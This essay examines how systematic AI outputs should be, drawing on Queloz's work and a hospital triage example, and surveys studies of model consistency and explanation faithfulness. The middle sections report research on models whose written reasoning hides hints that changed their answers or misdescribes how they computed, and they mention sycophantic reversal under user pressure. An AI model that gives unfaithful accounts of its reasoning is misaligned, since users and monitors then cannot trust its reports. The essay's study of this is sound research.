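But that makes six rules for six patients, and none of them covers Gita, who comes in with sudden weakness in one arm. Parsimony means using few principles. The assistant could replace all six rules with one: a patient needs a doctor at once if waiting could cause death or lasting harm, and otherwise can wait. Together with the medical facts, this rule implies all six verdicts, and also that Gita needs a doctor at once, since she may be having a stroke.

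The result resembles Euclid's geometry, with one principle at the top and everything else below it. But the claims below can also support the principle. If the principle had implied that Chloe could wait, the hospital would have had good reason to change it. According to a summary by the Union of International Associations, Rescher's 1979 book *Cognitive Systematization* contrasts the Euclidean model with a network in which claims support each other and none is more basic than the rest. Queloz's five dimensions are compatible with either model.

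A systematic set of claims can still be wrong. If the assistant's claims included one that sprained ankles are deadly, the same principle would imply that Ben should see a doctor at once, and the set would be just as systematic.

### Degrees of order

Each repair made the set more systematic. Queloz, by contrast, treats having recombinable parts as all or nothing, and each judgement had them from the start. Consistency can come in degrees, even though a set either contains a contradiction or does not, because sets differ in how many claims someone would have to withdraw to make them consistent. In the original set, that was one claim in six.

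*Alternative Systematicity Measures* compares formulas for how systematic a theory is. The basic idea is that a systematic theory implies a lot with few principles. Let $p$ be the number of principles and $c$ the number of claims they imply, counting the principles themselves. A measure that Beisbart, Betz and Brun proposed in 2021 is

$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{p-1}{c}\right)^2.$$

An alternative counts only what the principles imply beyond themselves, as a share of the most that any theory could achieve:

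$$S' = \frac{c-p}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of claims under consideration. In the hospital, these might be the six verdicts, the six rules for single complaints and the general principle about harm, so $n$ is 13. If we take the medical facts for granted, the scores are as follows.

| Principles | $p$ | $c$ | $S$ | $S'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules for single complaints | 6 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
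| Only the rule for chest pain | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| The general principle about harm | 1 | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 2021 measure gives every theory with a single principle the highest score, even one that covers only Ana. The alternative corrects this, but neither measure reflects how the principles are connected. Two principles might imply four further claims only together, or each might imply two of them separately. Each formula gives both cases the same score, although the first theory is more tightly connected. Counting therefore captures parsimony and comprehensiveness better than coherence.

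### When the dimensions conflict

Queloz compares making thought systematic to designing a car, where more speed may mean less safety. The principle about harm doesn't settle whether Ben or Dev should go first once the urgent patients have seen a doctor. The hospital could add that, among patients who can wait, those in more pain go first. It would then cover one more case, but with two principles instead of one.

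Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight parsimony has. Another of the proposed measures starts from a penalty,

$$\alpha(p-1) + (1-\alpha)(n-c),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of simplicity and $1-\alpha$ the weight of content. The rule about pain adds one principle and two claims, namely the rule itself and the verdict that Ben goes before Dev. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.5 for the extra principle and falls by 1 for the extra claims, so the rule is worth having. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the penalty rises by 0.75 and falls by only 0.5. With fifty patients waiting, the rule would settle so many more cases that it would pay at either weight.

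$\alpha$ should arguably be above 0.5, because at exactly 0.5 a principle that implies nothing but itself leaves the penalty unchanged, so a theory could accumulate useless principles. But this still leaves a wide range of possible weights, and logic does not determine which is right.

Covering more cases can also create a contradiction. The rules for single complaints do not apply to anyone with two complaints. Deleting the word "only" from those rules would cover these patients, but then a man who collapsed with chest pain and sprained his ankle as he fell would both need a doctor at once and be able to wait. The hospital might still prefer the broader rules and have a nurse settle the conflicts. In Rescher's view, the drive for completeness can force people to tolerate such inconsistency, and the result is defective but still a system.

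Order can also come at the expense of the facts. Queloz mentions that the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean le Rond d'Alembert rejected attempts to fit the world into a ready-made system and wanted principles to come from careful study of the phenomena. If a hospital left Finn off the list because his case was awkward, its set of claims would be tidier but worse.

### Putting claims into words

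An experienced nurse may sort patients well without being able to say how. Before anyone can check whether her judgements are consistent or follow from a principle, someone has to put them into words. *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, an earlier draft of Queloz's argument, lists explicitness alongside the other five dimensions. The published version treats it as a precondition for them, because they apply only to claims that someone has stated.

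An unstated claim can hide a contradiction. Suppose the hospital's staff have an unwritten rule that nobody is left waiting for more than four hours. Dev has been there for five hours, and the assistant's verdict is still that he can wait. The verdict is compatible with the length of his stay, and the contradiction appears only when someone states the four-hour rule. Even then, checking the claims two at a time would not reveal it, because any two of the three are compatible.

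Explicitness is a limited test of judgement. A nurse who cannot state her rule may still make better decisions than a colleague who can, although Socrates distrusted whatever people could not spell out. But demanding explicitness gives other people a way to check her decisions against each other.

This demand is harder for a neural network to meet. If the hospital's assistant is a language model, its weights contain no list of judgements. The six judgements exist only because someone asked about five patients, one of them twice. Queloz notes that training text is full of inconsistencies and that models embed some of these in their weights, along with more orderly sets of claims. So the assistant may be disposed to contradict itself about patients nobody has asked about.

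It can also be unclear what the assistant's claim is. If it answers "at once" nine times out of ten and "can wait" the tenth time, an evaluator has to decide whether that is one claim with an occasional slip or two conflicting claims. Asking the assistant for its principles helps only partly, because it might cite the danger of waiting while its verdicts depend on the patients' ages. The stated principle would then be one more claim to compare with the verdicts, and the evaluator would have to vary the cases or intervene on the network's activations to find out what the verdicts depend on.

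### An ideal that nobody fully attains

In *The Systemic Harmony of Fact*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Cognitive Harmony*, Rescher cites Wolff's older definition of a system as truths "arranged in accordance with the principles governing their connection". The Latin original requires truths to be connected both with one another and with their principles, so it already includes coherence and principledness.

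Wolff defines a system but doesn't address whether people can expect to have one. Johann Heinrich Lambert, another eighteenth-century philosopher, wrote of the system of truths as such, and Rescher agrees that truths form a system because facts constrain one another. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X, at the left of the middle row. Anyone who imagines it in the right-hand column has to change other facts too, such as which squares are empty. But Rescher denies that this guarantees a system of knowledge. In his view, people can only try to build one and hope to be proved right in hindsight.

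Kant called the unity of knowledge "only a projected unity" and compared it to an imaginary point on which lines converge. Someone drawing a street in perspective places every house using a vanishing point that doesn't exist in the street. Similarly, the idea of a complete and unified set of judgements can help the hospital decide what to repair next, even if it never finishes.

Hoyningen-Huene (2007), in *Systematicity*, argues that scientific knowledge is more systematic than other knowledge of the same subject, especially everyday knowledge. He uses "science" in a broad sense that includes the humanities. Everyday knowledge is somewhat systematic too; for example, we count the people in a room to find out how many there are. The comparison has to be within one subject, because detectives tracking a serial offender may know their case more systematically than researchers know a loosely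 organised field. By the same reasoning, it would be fair to compare the assistant's judgements with nurses' judgements about the same patients.

Hoyningen-Huene distinguishes eight dimensions of systematicity, and his 2013 book *Systematicity* adds a ninth, critical discourse. Two of them, the connectedness of knowledge and an ideal of completeness, are close to Queloz's coherence and comprehensiveness. Most of the others concern what scientists do, such as describing, predicting and defending claims. In a review also titled *Systematicity*, Rowbottom objects that a notion this broad adds little to a list of specific differences between science and everyday knowledge. In *The Nature of Science. A Dialogue* (Mantzavinos, 2016), a fictional student says that theology can be as systematic and connected as any science.

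Queloz's narrower list is less open to Rowbottom's objection. Telling the hospital that its assistant's judgements leave out Finn identifies something to repair, whereas just calling the assistant unsystematic would not help much. The student's example does not count against Queloz either, because he does not use systematicity to define science.

### Fragmented minds

An ideal can guide people who fail to live up to it, so human inconsistency is not in itself a reason against holding machines to the ideal of macrosystematicity. A nurse who realises that she has treated two similar patients differently will look for a relevant difference between them, or change one of the decisions. Queloz adds that an ideal would be pointless if everyone already lived up to it. Psychologists have documented many inconsistencies in human thought and behaviour, and some philosophers now study how a single mind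 can be divided into fragments. This evidence would count against Queloz if he were claiming that human thought is macrosystematic, just as a mind that could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn.

This answers the doubt about whether the ideal applies to imperfect thinkers, but leaves open how far anyone should pursue it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has questioned whether the natural sciences will ever arrive at one unified theory, and Bernard Williams and others have questioned whether ethical thought becomes more rational by becoming more systematic. Their doubts are relevant to the hospital, since deciding who goes first is partly an ethical matter. Urgency and time already waited may both count, without any principle that settles how to weigh them. In that case, two principles that sometimes conflict could be more accurate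 than a single one. Queloz thinks that how systematic a model needs to be depends on why its users need it to be systematic, for example to understand an answer or check that it is fair.

### Striving without desires

To strive for an ideal in Queloz's sense, a model doesn't need desires. It needs only robust dispositions to produce orderly output and to correct departures from order, whether through its own mechanisms or after outside feedback. He compares this to the way a language model tends to write grammatical sentences and correct ungrammatical ones, which we can describe without supposing that it cares about grammar. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly uses the language of goals to explain and predict what complex systems do, whether or not they are conscious.

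To be systematic, a body of claims must conform to the standards of systematicity, and something must correct it when it doesn't. A wall chart with six correct verdicts conforms, but if someone adds "Ana can wait", which contradicts them, nothing in the chart will remove the contradiction.

The word "robust" is important too. An assistant might withdraw whichever of judgements 1 and 6 the user doubts. That would remove the contradiction, but only because the assistant is disposed to agree with the user. It would be better evidence of striving if the assistant kept judgement 1 under pressure, gave the reasons about heart attacks, and reached the same verdict on a similar patient in a new conversation.

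Queloz mentions in his draft that developers sometimes have one AI agent check another's output for consistency. The pair then has the disposition to correct mistakes, which either agent might lack alone.

Queloz's definition may seem too easy to satisfy. A hospital database that does not allow two different priorities for the same patient reliably prevents one kind of contradiction, yet few people would say it strives for anything. Queloz can reply that the database meets the definition only for a small part of one dimension, since it cannot detect that it has more rules than it needs or that the reasons for two verdicts conflict. People who think real striving involves caring about the truth will still find the word misleading, but they can say "reliably tends towards" instead and test models for it in the same way.

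## Why people want systematic answers from opaque models

Models that sort hospital patients make mistakes, and staff who cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions need some other way to judge them. If the model were always right, it might not matter whether its decisions also followed from a few principles. Queloz therefore asks what people gain by putting their own thoughts in order, and whether they need the same from a model. He finds five functions of systematising thought, which he calls constitutive, hermeneutic, epistemological, critical and didactic.

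### The five functions

The constitutive function concerns whether someone is thinking about anything at all. A person who sees a stick as straight in the air and bent in the water, and is indifferent to the conflict, is not treating these as two views of one stick. Queloz draws on Kant and other Enlightenment philosophers for the idea that a thinker may hold many contradictory views but must at least be bothered by contradictions. Otherwise, the thinker believes nothing definite. Bernard Williams wrote that if people's beliefs change too often for internal reasons, these states are "something like propositional moods" rather than beliefs.

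A robot would have this problem if its camera detected an apple on the table, its language model described the table as empty, and nothing in the robot treated this as a conflict. Its pictures and sentences would not represent the same table. Similarly, a companion chatbot doesn't seem like a single character if it says on Monday that it loves jazz and on Tuesday that it has always hated it. Users can't look up its real opinion in the weights, so they can judge only by what it says. This argument justifies demanding little more than consistency, and it applies only where people want to treat a model's sentences as expressing beliefs.

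The hermeneutic function is to make thoughts intelligible. In his earlier draft, Queloz imagines a device that lights up red only in the presence of an F. Its owner can sort things into Fs and non-Fs but doesn't know what follows from being an F, so "F" is an empty label. A network that outputs a bare scientific hypothesis leaves researchers in a similar position. To understand the hypothesis, they need to know which observations support it, what it rules out and which general principles it falls under. The network's weights don't display these connections, so either the output has to include them or the researchers have to work them out. Researchers can gain this understanding even if the model itself understands nothing.

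People also use order to decide what to accept, which is its epistemological function. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) gives the example of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Their statements may fit together, but they will probably conflict eventually with something the detective has firmly established, and then all the witnesses become suspect. Someone who understands how a thermometer works has a reason to trust even a surprising reading. Users of an opaque model have no such reason, so apart from its track record, they have to rely on how well its claims fit with what they already know. The model should also justify its answers with few principles, because any answer can be justified if each one is allowed a new principle.

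The critical function of systematicity is to expose conflicts among claims people already accept. A model can point out that a user's views on two subjects don't fit together, and a user can ask a model to state its principles and then look for cases where it departs from them. This matters most when the model has power over someone. We expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show how their decisions follow from general principles, applied the same way to everyone. A defendant whose sentence depends partly on a network's prediction of reoffending may want the same. Opacity makes this harder because the defendant cannot see a bias in the weights, or confirm that the developers have removed one.

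Finally, order helps people learn and remember. Sixteenth-century Protestant theologians began to publish "systems" of doctrine mainly to clear up confusion about what followers of the new faith should believe. An AI tutor can similarly organise trigonometry for a student, adding detail wherever the student asks for it. Queloz includes persuasion in this didactic function, since people find a well-organised message more credible. This is also a danger with an opaque model, because a well-organised lesson is persuasive whether or not its content is right, and beginners are least able to tell.

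### Is explainability part of systematicity?

Queloz argues that the demand for explainable AI is usually part of a wider demand for systematicity. An explanation is of limited use if it contradicts the model's other explanations, or if it rests on a principle that the model does not follow in the next case. People therefore want an explanation that fits into an orderly whole.

An engineer's needs are a good test of this thesis. Suppose the lender's network approves every application that arrives as a blurred scan. The engineer wants to know what in the network causes this. A well-ordered justification of the approvals would be useless, because they have no justification. The engineer also wants an account of the network that is consistent and traces many errors to few causes, but these are properties of a theory about the network, not of its answers. Queloz can accept this example, because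 his thesis is about what users want from a model's outputs, and he grants that developers may mainly need to know the mechanism.

Some users need to know the mechanism too, such as a rejected applicant who suspects that their postcode counted against them. Fairness, which Queloz discusses under the critical function, thus depends partly on what caused a decision. He writes that systematisation lets others verify that a decision rests on the right considerations, but this is true only if the considerations the model states are the ones that caused the decision. The demands for explainability and systematicity therefore overlap, but a lender can meet one without meeting the other. It can explain what caused one refusal without showing that it treats similar applicants alike, or give an orderly set of reasons without showing what caused the refusal.

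### Adding 36 and 59

The main objection to relying on orderly explanations is that they may not describe what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a simple case. Researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two routes working in parallel:

1. One route estimates the size of the sum, placing it somewhere near 92.
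2. The other works out only the last digit. Six plus nine ends in 5.
3. Later parts of the network combine the two results and arrive at 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance, so nothing in its training made its explanation match its actual method.

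The model's explanation of how it adds is excellent by the standards of macrosystematicity, because it is consistent, follows from a few general rules and covers every sum. It also agrees with every correct answer the model gives, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computations to discover that it adds in another way; comparing explanations with correct answers would never have revealed this.

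They found a worse mismatch with harder problems. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, the model's internal states included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the network does, even on short prompts.

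### How often written reasoning omits what mattered

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Most measurements of faithfulness avoid looking inside the model and change the prompt instead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts the idea like this. Add a single factor $\Delta$ to a prompt $X$, giving

$$X' = X \oplus \Delta,$$

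and compare the new decision $Y'$ with the original decision $Y$. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions $\Delta$ when $Y' \neq Y$ and leaves it out when $Y' = Y$. The test is practical but crude. If an applicant's postcode lowers their score without pushing it below the threshold for approval, the decision stays the same, and an explanation that correctly mentions the postcode fails.

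Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a similar test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used two methods to check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

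| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
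| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. The phrase search accepted wording such as "the professor believes", whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor's opinion, claims to set it aside and then argues for the same answer could pass the phrase search but fail with the judge. Any single figure for faithfulness therefore depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging an influence.

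Differences between models were just as large. By the judge's count, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that had changed its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%. Model size accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Young based the experiment on a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests it was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

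Even the higher figures may be overestimates, because all of Young's hints were misleading. He cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, models often leave out influences that led them to the right answer.

Many users see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words that refer to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. This is weak evidence that models conceal anything. Young's prompts, for example, told the models to select one option, and a reply that does only that would not mention the hint. But a user who reads only the final answer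 will usually not learn about the hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer yes both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?". If it gives plausible reasons each time, something other than those reasons must have contributed to at least one of the answers. This supports Queloz, because a consistency check exposed the problem without anyone looking inside the model. In the paper's own tests, tools for examining internal states did not improve explanations of a small model's behaviour. But passing a consistency check doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are complete, as the addition example makes clear.

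Asking a model directly may work better than waiting for it to mention an influence. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models which small change to the input would have changed their answer, then tested that change. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, though that trend has to flatten at some point. This need not contradict Young's finding that size hardly matters, because the tasks are different. A large model may be good at predicting what would change its answer and still not mention a hint when nobody has asked about one.

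Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of its own recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, reflects the model's later behaviour well. This is compatible with the omissions Young found. If a model writes that it will delete a file and then does so, its reasoning is useful to whoever monitors it, even if it leaves out what prompted the decision.

### Justifications and reports

Whether unfaithfulness matters depends on how people use the explanation. The school method of carrying proves that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can check the proof without knowing who wrote it. It fully justifies the answer even though it is false as a report of what the model did. Similarly, if a proof checker accepted a model's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could rely on the theorem regardless of how the model found the proof or whether its account of its methods was accurate.

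A formal proof can meet the epistemological demand without meeting others. A proof of 17 million lines gives excellent grounds for accepting a theorem, but reading it through is hardly a way to understand why the theorem is true. To understand that, mathematicians need a shorter account that connects the result with others they know. They can check both the proof and the shorter account on their merits, so neither has to describe the model's search.

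Most explanations, unlike a proof, don't establish that an answer is correct. Suppose a model recommends a drug and cites two clinical trials. A doctor can check whether the trials exist and support the recommendation, which may be enough for this patient. But if the model chose the drug because its name came up first in the patient's file, it may recommend the wrong drug to the next patient. Someone who has to decide how far to trust a model in cases they won't check needs to know how it reaches its answers.

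Some written reasoning neither justifies a model's answer nor describes how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes solutions to mathematics problems in which a model makes a mistake in one step, later continues as if it had not, and arrives at the right answer. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different result. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared the correctness of answers with the faithfulness of the reasoning across several datasets and models and found no consistent connection. Models did tend to be less certain of unfaithful answers, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

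### Order is no proof of truth

Even a faithful and systematic explanation can be false. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen holds that the real test of a theory is whether it agrees with what people can observe. Systematicity may help scientists organise their thoughts, but it doesn't guarantee that a theory is right about things nobody can observe. Queloz replies that scientists have to choose which claims to include in a theory before they can test it as a whole, and that they choose partly by how well a claim fits with others. He adds that van Fraassen agrees that science seeks explanations that are both systematic and answerable to evidence.

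The reply is sound, but it makes the value of fit depend on what a claim has to fit with. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz discusses a principle from the medieval philosopher Walter Burley that shows how far one falsehood can spread. Suppose it is true that a bank is in Vienna ($P$) and that Ann applied for a loan on Monday ($Q$).

1. Since $P$ is true, "$P$ or not-$Q$" is true as well.
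2. Someone now comes to believe, wrongly, that the bank is not in Vienna, but keeps "$P$ or not-$Q$".
3. It follows that not-$Q$, so Ann did not apply on Monday.

$Q$ could have been any other truth, so a single error can overturn any of them. A careful reasoner would avoid this by giving up "$P$ or not-$Q$" along with $P$, its only support. This requires tracking which claims support which, and it is hard to verify that an opaque model does so.

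A language model can also generate as many supporting claims as a user requests, and these may agree with one another because they all come from the same mistake. Agreement among claims is better evidence when some of them come from outside the model, such as from measurements or reliable records. Queloz similarly suggests that when two accounts are equally coherent, we should prefer the one that agrees with authoritative sources.

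### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Some philosophers of science think scientists can learn from a model without understanding how it works. In a 2022 paper, Emily Sullivan argued that how much a model helps us understand the world is limited by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. For example, doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is malignant, so a network that identifies skin cancer in photographs can add to their understanding. Another network was supposed to recognise people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, but it explained nothing, however accurate it was, because there was no comparable evidence for a link.

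Sullivan's view fits well with the hermeneutic function, since the evidence for a link comes from outside the network and relates the network's outputs to the rest of what scientists know. But Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that she is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They think that explaining why a particular mole is malignant would also require understanding the network better than anyone currently does.

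The skin cancer example supports their objection. A mole's appearance matters to the diagnosis, but this doesn't show that the network responds to the right aspects of it. The network might instead respond to the rulers that doctors sometimes place next to suspicious moles. Researchers could test for this by cropping the rulers out of the photographs, without tracing the whole computation. They therefore need to know which features the network's classifications depend on, but this is considerably less than an engineer would need to know to repair it.

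### Where the truth may not be systematic

The epistemological function depends on truths fitting together. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and a model trained on only the first fact can infer the second. Queloz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects models to overcome gaps and errors in their training data because there is a "relatively simple web of truth" to discover. Value pluralists doubt that ethics has such a web. They hold that several distinct values conflict and that no common measure or fixed ranking settles the conflicts.

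Suppose Ann, a doctor, has promised to be at her daughter's concert, but a patient unexpectedly needs her to stay. We can write $O(a)$ for "Ann ought to go to the concert" and $O(b)$ for "Ann ought to stay".

1. Ann ought to go, and she ought to stay: $O(a)$ and $O(b)$.
2. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both: $O(a \wedge b)$.
3. She cannot do both, and nobody ought to do what is impossible: not $O(a \wedge b)$.

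At least one step of this argument has to be rejected. A Kantian rejects the first and holds that one of the obligations was only apparent. Utilitarians reject it too, because they think the only real obligation is to bring about the most good. Williams rejected the second step. On his view both obligations are real, and the one Ann fails to meet still gives her a reason to feel regret, apologise and make amends. Someone who gives up a false belief about geography is left with no similar reason.

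Queloz describes such truths as inconsistent, but on Williams's solution they don't contradict each other. Instead, no principle determines which obligation takes priority. Pluralism therefore threatens principledness and parsimony more than consistency.

David Wiggins and Williams gave a reason to think that no such principle exists. Physicists can hope to find simple laws because they study a reality beneath appearances, but ethics has no such hidden level, only a great variety of human concerns. Queloz adds that these concerns come from many traditions that were combined haphazardly over time, so it would be surprising if they formed a neat system. Other critics of ethical theory include Isaiah Berlin, Alasdair MacIntyre and Sophie Grace Chappell, who emphasises that one can reject system in ethics and still believe that there are truths about values. By contrast, the psychologist Joshua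 Greene argues that we must make our values clear and consistent before we put them into machines.

If the pluralists are right, a model cannot fill gaps in its knowledge of ethics the way it can in geography. The fact that Ann should stay with this patient implies little about what she should do if the patient is less ill or the concert matters more. Developers could also do harm by removing conflicts from the values they train a model on, because the model should represent those conflicts. Queloz discusses a model called Kaleido that is designed to preserve them. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being, with scores for how relevant each one is and whether it counts for or against the lie.

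Such a list can remind people of something they have overlooked, but Queloz argues that it cannot make the decision for them. Even if a model predicts perfectly which considerations Ann would find relevant, she still has to judge what matters most to her and act on it. If she decides always to follow the model's advice, that is also her own decision. The more the values conflict, the more the outcome depends on this kind of judgement.

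This argument is strongest for personal choices, where two people may reasonably decide differently, and weaker for hospitals, courts and lenders. Suppose a hospital has no principle for weighing urgency against time already waited, and leaves each case to whoever is on duty. Two patients with the same symptoms and the same wait may then receive different treatment, and neither will be satisfied to hear that values conflict. Even a pluralist can want the hospital to choose one way of weighing urgency against waiting time and apply it to everyone, while admitting that another hospital might reasonably choose differently.

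## How consistent and principled current language models are

A hospital that wants to treat similar patients the same way has to know whether its model's answer depends on the patient or on how a nurse phrased the question. Consistency is the easiest dimension of macrosystematicity to test, because an evaluator can catch a contradiction without knowing which answer is right. It is much harder to measure whether a model's answers support one another or follow from a few principles.

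### The same question in other words

Suppose a nurse describes one patient in four different ways, and the assistant answers "at once" three times and "can wait" once. A simple measure of consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree. With answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to $m$ wordings, it is

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Four answers make six pairs, three of which match, so the assistant scores 50%.

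*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
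| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected three of the four models. GPT-5's score fell more, but it ran with its reasoning set to a minimum, so it would probably do better in normal use. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier than people would. Typos lowered every model's score. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason first barely helped, reducing its average loss on the most damaging changes to words from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

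Accuracy can hide inconsistency, since a model may get one question wrong after a change of wording and another one right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance of a model's results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ comes from some questions being harder than others and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ from the same question going well in one wording and badly in another. If a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and a second question in only two, $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.0625 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variance.

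Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed even with the same wording. They also don't show how often answers change, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little variance, and a few unstable answers can make up much of it.

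### Probabilities that have to fit together

Forecasts allow stricter tests, because the laws of probability connect the answers to different questions. For any events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

Suppose a lender asks a model how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and the model gives 60%. In a separate conversation, the lender asks how likely the applicant is to fail to repay, and the model gives 60% again. Someone betting on these probabilities would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the applicant repays, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the applicant doesn't. They would spend €1.20 and get back €1 whether or not the applicant repaid.

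A model would break the second law if it gave a 30% chance that the applicant repays and a 40% chance that the applicant repays and also takes out another loan. These probabilities cannot both be correct, because every case in which both things happen is a case in which the applicant repays.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea of guaranteed profit into a measure. For an event and its negation, with forecasts $p$ and $q$, the size of the violation is

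$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

This is zero when $p + q = 1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check, and the lender's two answers of 60% score 0.04. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.06 because a ten-point gap is a much larger difference in odds when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%.

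They ran ten such checks on several models, asking each question separately. The table gives the share of checks that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
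| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and by B | 24% | 23% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

The checks in the third and fourth rows only require a forecast to stay within a range, whereas the others require exact agreement, so the lower failure rates in those two rows don't show that o1-mini understood "and" better than "not". A model could pass the first two checks by answering 50% to everything. Even so, across the models tested, failures on the check in the last row were closely associated with poor forecasts (the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other), though better models may simply be better at both.

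The figures for o1-mini are only a starting point, since much stronger models have replaced it. But contradictions can also come from the way people assemble newer systems. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examines agents built from several components and lists forecasts for mutually exclusive outcomes. For example, the forecasts gave each of the NBA's two conferences a 53% chance of producing the winner of the 2026 Finals. Either forecast is reasonable on its own, but together they add up to 106%.

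### Explaining a concept and then using it

Coherence requires a model's claims to support one another, so its explanation of a concept should match how it applies the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

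The seven models in this test defined concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still misjudged about 27% of examples of it. It failed 40% of the time when it had to produce an example under some constraint, and just as often when it had to edit one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, because they think no human who could give the definition would fail in these ways.

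They support this last claim with selected examples of mistakes, not with human results on the same tasks. The claim is convincing for rhyme schemes but less so for psychology, where models had to decide whether posts from an online forum showed a given bias. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a stranger's complaint is an example of it.

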